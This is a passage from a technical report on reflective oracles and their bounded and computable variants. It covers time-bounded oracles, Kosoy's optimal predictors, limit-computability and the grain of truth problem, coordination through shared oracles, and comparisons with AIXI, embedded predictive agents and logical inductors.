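Up to the constant c, this covers both of the post's theorems. A program that uses f units of memory has at most exponentially many possible states, so if it halts, it halts within exponentially many steps. In exponential time, an ordinary program can also try every series of choices a nondeterministic program could make. With a polynomial time limit, the oracle therefore lets programs solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Some of these provably have no ordinary polynomial-time solution.

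To get the upper bound that the commenter asked for, we can describe a correct set of answers for the limit t by polynomial equations and inequalities. This description has exponential length, because there are at most exponentially many queries and exponentially many runs of each program. John Canny showed in 1988 that an ordinary program can decide whether such a system has a solution using memory polynomial in the length of the system's description. To find the answer of a program that uses the oracle, we add the condition that the program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 and test whether the system still has a solution. This works if the program answers correctly with probability above 1/2 whichever correct oracle it uses. The problems that such programs can solve within a polynomial limit therefore lie between exponential time and exponential memory.

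### More expensive than the programs it predicts

The oracle is computable, but computing it takes exponentially longer than running the programs it predicts. The time hierarchy theorem implies that some problems a program can solve in 2^f steps can't be solved much faster. A single oracle query is enough to solve them, so any program that computes the oracle's answers for every limit t needs time exponential in t. The same is true for an ε-reflective oracle with ε below 1/2. It has to answer the queries about the cells in the grid correctly too, because the programs for those cells flip no coins and every query about them uses the threshold 1/2.

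The oracle's guarantee also doesn't cover the program that computes it. Let C again be the machine that computes the oracle's answer about C and outputs the opposite. C now halts, because computing the oracle involves simulating each program for at most t steps. If C finished within t steps, the oracle's answer about it would have to be correct, which is impossible because C outputs the opposite. So C takes longer than t steps, and the oracle's answer about it may be wrong. An oracle with a higher limit can cover C, but computing that oracle takes longer than the higher limit.

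If the players of a game had to compute the oracle themselves, they would spend almost all of their time doing so. The game would also have to be much simpler than the computers running them.

A program that calls the oracle without computing it can be among the programs the oracle covers. *Bounded Oracle Induction* uses a bounded oracle to build a version of a logical inductor, a predictor that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and learns from many competing programs. This predictor queries the oracle about its own output. If the competing programs run for f steps on day d, and the predictor considers l bits on that day, the post says the oracle needs a time limit of O(l³ + d³l² + l·f + f·log f). This limit applies to the programs that the oracle has to predict and doesn't include the time needed to compute the oracle itself.

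### Predictors that no fast program can beat

Vanessa Kosoy developed another bounded counterpart of reflective oracles, which trades correctness for speed. In *Reflection with optimal predictors*, the task is to estimate a function f with values between 0 and 1, on inputs x drawn at random from a given distribution. A predictor is a program that runs in time polynomial in k, the size of the problem, and j, a measure of the predictor's computing power. It can flip coins, and for each k and j it receives a string of advice whose length grows only logarithmically with them.

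A predictor P is optimal if no other predictor Q of this kind has a noticeably smaller average squared error:

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + δ(k, j).

Here δ is an error term whose average over j, taken in a certain way, has to become small as k grows. P can satisfy this definition without being accurate. Suppose f(x) is a bit that a secure cipher hides, so that no fast program can guess it better than chance. Always estimating 1/2 is then optimal, although the estimate is always off by 1/2. A bounded reflective oracle has to be right about every program within its limit, but an optimal predictor only has to do as well on average as other fast predictors.

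Kosoy handles predictions that affect what they predict by defining a reflective system, a collection of functions whose values can depend on the source code of the predictors for the whole collection. The dependence must be continuous, meaning that finitely many of the predictor programs determine each value to any given precision. By the main theorem, every reflective system has a collection of predictors that are each optimal for the function that results when all of them are used together.

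The theorem allows random advice because a function that does the opposite of what is predicted could make a predictor with fixed advice fail. The proof uses a fixed point among probability distributions over advice strings. A second theorem shows that fixed advice is enough for a finite collection of functions if small changes in the predictions can cause only small changes in the functions.

*Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems* applies this to games with a fixed, finite number of players and actions, in which the payoffs depend on a randomly drawn input. CDT is causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by its causal effects. Each agent uses an optimal predictor to estimate its payoff from each action, taking into account that the other agents do the same, and chooses the action with the highest estimate. Kosoy proved that an agent who switches to another strategy that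 uses somewhat less computing power can gain at most a small amount, which shrinks to zero as k grows. This is an approximate Nash equilibrium that only considers switches to strategies within that limit on computing power.

Kosoy proved a similar result for agents that choose each action with probability proportional to 2^(u/T), where u is the action's estimated payoff and T is called the temperature. A higher temperature makes the choice more random. These agents maximize their expected payoff plus T times the entropy of their choice, a measure of its randomness. Their behaviour changes gradually as the estimates change, so fixed advice is enough if all agents have the same bound on computing power and the temperature doesn't fall too fast as k grows.

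The commenter who raised the difficulty of computing equilibria thought this approach might be better to work with than reflective oracles, because its extra complications could come from real difficulties that the simpler theory leaves out. However, the commenter found the theorems hard to follow. Kosoy replied that the number of strategies stays fixed in these results, so the difficulty comes from computing the payoffs, not from the size of the game.

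The predictors run in polynomial time only if they are given their advice, and the theorems don't provide a fast way to compute it. Kosoy interprets the advice as the result of an earlier computation that may require a great deal of computing power, or may even be impossible for any program.

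## Does computability in the limit bring the ideal closer to a real reasoner?

Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, and so are the ideal agents built on them. A real reasoner has to stop at some point and act on what it has computed so far. Researchers disagree about whether limit-computability makes the ideal a better guide to such reasoners.

### The case for limit-computability

The theorem about limit-computable oracles was part of a solution to the grain of truth problem in game theory. A player has a grain of truth if its prior gives positive probability to the other players' actual strategies. The problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players whose priors cover that set.

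Small sets are easy to find. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such set contains the strategies that cooperate until round t, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects an opponent from this set has a best strategy in the same set. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, this is no longer true. Leike and colleagues call this failure typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

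With a reflective oracle, they found a suitable set that contains every computable strategy and is small enough to be limit-computable. From this they claim that programs can approximate their results, and they suggest that practical methods could follow. Wyeth and colleagues repeat the claim, but describe computability theory as "only" a "conceptual tool" for solving the game-theoretic problem.

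The argument for caring about computability in the limit is that if no program's guesses converge to an ideal, however slowly, we have little reason to expect what we learn from the ideal to apply to real programs. A construction that works high in the arithmetical hierarchy may be impossible at lower levels. Reflective oracles were once a worrying example because the first existence proof gave no way to approximate them. The limit search removed that worry by providing one.

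Leike and Hutter use the same criterion in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*. They conclude that finite computation cannot approximate AIXI because AIXI is not limit-computable, although the bounds in Leike's thesis leave open whether this is true for every universal machine.

### Halting with the answer or being right eventually

According to the opposing argument, the important distinction is lower in the hierarchy, between programs that halt with the right answer and programs that only settle on it eventually. We don't know how many steps a program of the second kind needs. Going up another level adds a second unknown number, which seems a smaller change than adding the first.

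For example, suppose we want to know whether a program halts on every input. We choose two numbers, m and n, and guess yes if the program halts on every input from 0 to m within n steps. The guess is right if m is large enough and n is large enough for that m. This question is not limit-computable, but the procedure looks much like a limit computation with one more number to choose.

The two levels still differ in practice. With one unknown number, we can let the program run and be sure that its guesses will eventually be right and stay right, but with two, no computable schedule for increasing m and n works for every program, since such a schedule would make the question limit-computable. For example, if we set both numbers to k and increase k, we will always answer no for a program that halts on every input but takes too long on the larger ones.

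This difference matters to someone who can wait forever, but anyone who has to stop gets no guarantee about the current guess at either level, because there is no computable bound on when the guesses become reliable.

A second objection is that no actual agent would compute an oracle before it started to reason. On this view, a reflective oracle is part of a definition of perfect reasoners whose world contains other perfect reasoners. The hope is that studying them will teach us about imperfect reasoners, who are uncertain about the results of their own computations and about each other. The model's value then depends on whether its lessons apply to imperfect reasoners, and an approximation algorithm for the oracle would not show that they do.

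### An early guess about AIXI

Before the 2016 theorems, one guess was that a variant of the reflective oracle was probably limit-computable but a version of AIXI built on it probably was not.

The first half was right for the later definition but would have been wrong for the early oracle that had to answer 0 about any program that might fail to halt. That oracle decides the halting problem, and a reflective oracle that does so cannot be limit-computable.

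The second half of the guess was wrong, because comparing actions with a single oracle query gives a policy that is both exactly optimal and limit-computable. The guess was reasonable at the time, since exact optimality is hard to compute for ordinary AIXI.

### Two players who stop early

A thought experiment constructed for this report shows what can go wrong when agents approximate the oracle separately. Two players, A and B, each choose door 0 or door 1, and both win if they choose different doors. Each player asks a shared oracle whether the other chooses door 1 with probability above 1/2, then chooses door 0 if the answer is yes and door 1 if it is no. The oracle's answers are consistent if A always chooses door 0 and B always chooses door 1, if they do the reverse, or if both choose each door with probability 1/2.

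Suppose instead that each player runs the limit search itself. A stops when its chain of tables first reaches level m, B stops at level n, and each uses its last table in place of the oracle. The search reaches every level in finite time, so both players are ordinary programs that always halt, and every reflective oracle predicts both correctly.

The players' own tables may be wrong about each other. The test of A's table at level m simulates machines for only m steps, so it can't detect a wrong entry about B unless B finishes within m steps. B takes more than n steps, because it has to write a table with n entries. The test can therefore guarantee that A is right about B only if m is greater than n. By the same reasoning, B is guaranteed to be right about A only if n is greater than m. At most one player has a guarantee, and if m and n are close together, neither does.

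For example, suppose the search tries small values first and nothing else in the tables affects the entries about A and B. Both entries are then still 0, which is also the guess when a table doesn't cover the query yet. Each player predicts that the other will choose door 0, so both choose door 1 and lose. Every reflective oracle answers 1 about both players.

If B searches much longer, its table eventually covers A's entire run. B then knows that A chooses door 1, so B chooses door 0 and both win. In Matching Pennies, the same advantage would let B win every round, whereas players who share a reflective oracle each win half the time on average.

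Running both searches for longer does not solve the problem. B's search will eventually be right about any fixed version of A, but if A also keeps searching, B has to predict a new program at each stage, each slower to run than the last. The limit theorem guarantees only that the guesses converge for each fixed query, whereas two improving players need guesses that stay accurate as the queries change.

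The players would do better to compute one table in advance and both use it. They would then be short programs that look up answers, and a table that passes the test is approximately right about such programs. But they would have to agree on a table.

### Sharing one oracle

Even players with perfect oracles can fail if their oracles differ, because each oracle is right only about players who use it. In the game with two doors, suppose A's oracle predicts door 0 for A and door 1 for B, while B's oracle predicts the reverse. Both oracles are reflective, and two limit searches that try values in different orders could settle on them. A expects B to choose door 1, so A chooses door 0. B expects A to choose door 1, so B also chooses door 0, and they lose every time.

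Wyeth and colleagues accordingly describe a reflective oracle as selecting a fixed point that all the players know. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) list the need for a shared oracle as a limitation of both their own theory and earlier work. They call the result "precomputed consistency", because the oracle has made the players' predictions consistent before the game begins. They leave open how agents could reach approximately consistent predictions without a shared oracle.

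Players could instead agree on a search program, including the order in which it lists queries and tries values. The program is a finite text that determines a single oracle in the limit. But players who stop the search early also have to agree on when to stop, or they may use different tables.

A shared oracle also doesn't guarantee good play, because the players' priors matter. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian agents who play Matching Pennies repeatedly without knowing the rules. The first, who wins when the coins match, keeps repeating heads, heads, tails. The second always plays heads. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds, and either player could win every round by changing strategy. Neither does, because each player's prior makes it very likely that any departure from its routine will lead to zero reward forever. Both priors give positive probability to the truth, but neither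 player ever collects the evidence that would correct its mistake.

### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to study agents that are part of the world they predict. AIXI predicts its observations and rewards but treats its own actions as choices made from outside the world. Their agents have beliefs about whole universes that include their own behaviour, so they predict their own actions too.

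This changes how an agent evaluates an action, because the action becomes evidence about other agents that reason similarly. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent can conclude that if it cooperates, its copy probably will too, which makes cooperation the better choice.

These predictions are consistent only if the agent's hypotheses include universes that contain agents like itself. Meulemans and colleagues show that a reflective oracle makes this possible, extending constructions by Leike and colleagues and by Wyeth and colleagues. When several of these agents interact, each comes to act optimally given its beliefs, and its beliefs come to match what it observes. But its beliefs may remain wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently.

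They also introduce an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers questions about one predictor, a weighted mixture of all the machines that can use the oracle. Each question is whether the predictor assigns a probability above p to the next bit being b after the history h. The answer may be random only when the probability is exactly p.

If a machine has some probability of not halting, the new oracle does not assign that probability to either output, so the mixture stays closer to ordinary Solomonoff induction. However, all agents must share the same prior and oracle. For each bit of output, a machine must also fix a limit on its oracle calls before making any, which rules out exact planning over an infinite future. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists for every suitable prior, but they do not know whether it is unique.

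Leaving out the lost probability can also make the oracle harder to compute. If the prior weights are estimable and add up to one, every name of the oracle decides the halting problem. This report's proof adapts the one for Chaitin's constant.

A program can estimate s from a name by binary search and approximate s from below by simulating all the machines in parallel. For an ordinary program e, the machine that runs e and outputs 0 if e halts adds its weight w to s exactly when e halts. Once the simulated sum is certain to be within w of s, e will never halt if it is still running.

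Some reflective oracles have names that can't be used to decide the halting problem, so an oracle of the new kind with these weights requires more computing power than the weakest reflective oracles. It may still be limit-computable, since the halting problem is. The search method for reflective oracles doesn't apply directly, because the new predictor's forecasts are ratios, which can fall as the simulation continues.

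### Approximating the oracle with a learned model

For practical use, Meulemans and colleagues turn to learned models instead of the limit search. They suggest that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, could replace the oracle if trained on data from agents that predict one another. The network would make each prediction with a fixed amount of computation, without simulating agents that simulate each other forever.

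If the network's predictions were imperfect, it could reason explicitly through a few rounds of "I expect that you expect". This reasoning adds no information and would not help an ideal predictor, but the extra computation may bring the network's prediction closer to the ideal.

The comparison with neural networks is explicitly an analogy, and the theorems do not cover such networks. The ideal agents start with a prior over all the hypotheses and update it exactly on a single unbroken history. Developers train neural networks by making small adjustments to fit many separate examples. It is an open problem whether this training can produce reliable forecasts in a world that changes as other agents learn.

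A practical approximation would probably also lose the grain of truth. The ideal agent's hypotheses are machines with an uncomputable oracle, and a neural network is unlikely to represent all the relevant ones. Meulemans and colleagues do not know whether predictions would then get slightly worse or fail badly.

One of their results shows that approximating the planning alone can cause failure. They consider agents that look a fixed number of steps ahead and value what comes after by predicting their own future behaviour. For some computable environments and some choices of universal machine, such an agent never approaches the best response to its own beliefs, even with a perfect oracle and a grain of truth. Agents that use the reflective universal inductor avoid the problem if they look further ahead over time and make ever smaller errors.

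A shared network could give agents some of the consistency of a shared oracle, since they would all consult the same predictions. But those predictions would change the agents' behaviour, so training would have to reach a point where the network correctly predicts the behaviour of agents that use it. Limit-computability doesn't help with this, because the theorem concerns a search through tables, which nobody proposes as a way to train a network.

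### Computable alternatives

Another way to get a computable ideal is to limit the hypotheses. Marcus Hutter's AIXItl restricts AIXI to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per action. We could limit a reflective predictor in the same way, but running all these programs takes up to about t · 2^l steps, so the predictor is slower than any of its hypotheses. Two such predictors cannot include each other among their hypotheses, for the same reason that two players who stop their searches early cannot both be sure of predicting each other. Time-bounded oracles avoid this only because the time needed to compute the oracle isn't included in the running time of the programs that use it.

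Logical inductors, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, are computable without any oracle. Each day, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, and these act as prices at which trading programs can buy and sell bets on those sentences. By definition, no trading program that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits against a logical inductor while risking only a limited amount.

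This guarantee also holds only in the limit. Each provable sentence's probability approaches one and each disprovable sentence's approaches zero, but no computable function bounds how long this takes. If one did, we could use the limiting probabilities of sentences of the form "program M outputs 1" to build a computable consistent guesser. The limiting probabilities are therefore limit-computable but not estimable, like the answers of the reflective oracle that the search finds.

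However, some of the guarantees for logical inductors cover sequences of questions that change from day to day, and the limit search does not provide such guarantees. One such sequence contains, for each day n, the sentence "the probability of this sentence on day n is below p". This sentence resembles the liar machine, which outputs 1 with probability exactly p when its query uses the threshold p. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the probability given to each day's sentence on that day approaches p. The sentence is true if the computed probability is even slightly below p and false otherwise, but trading programs cannot exploit this difference because their trades must change continuously with the prices.
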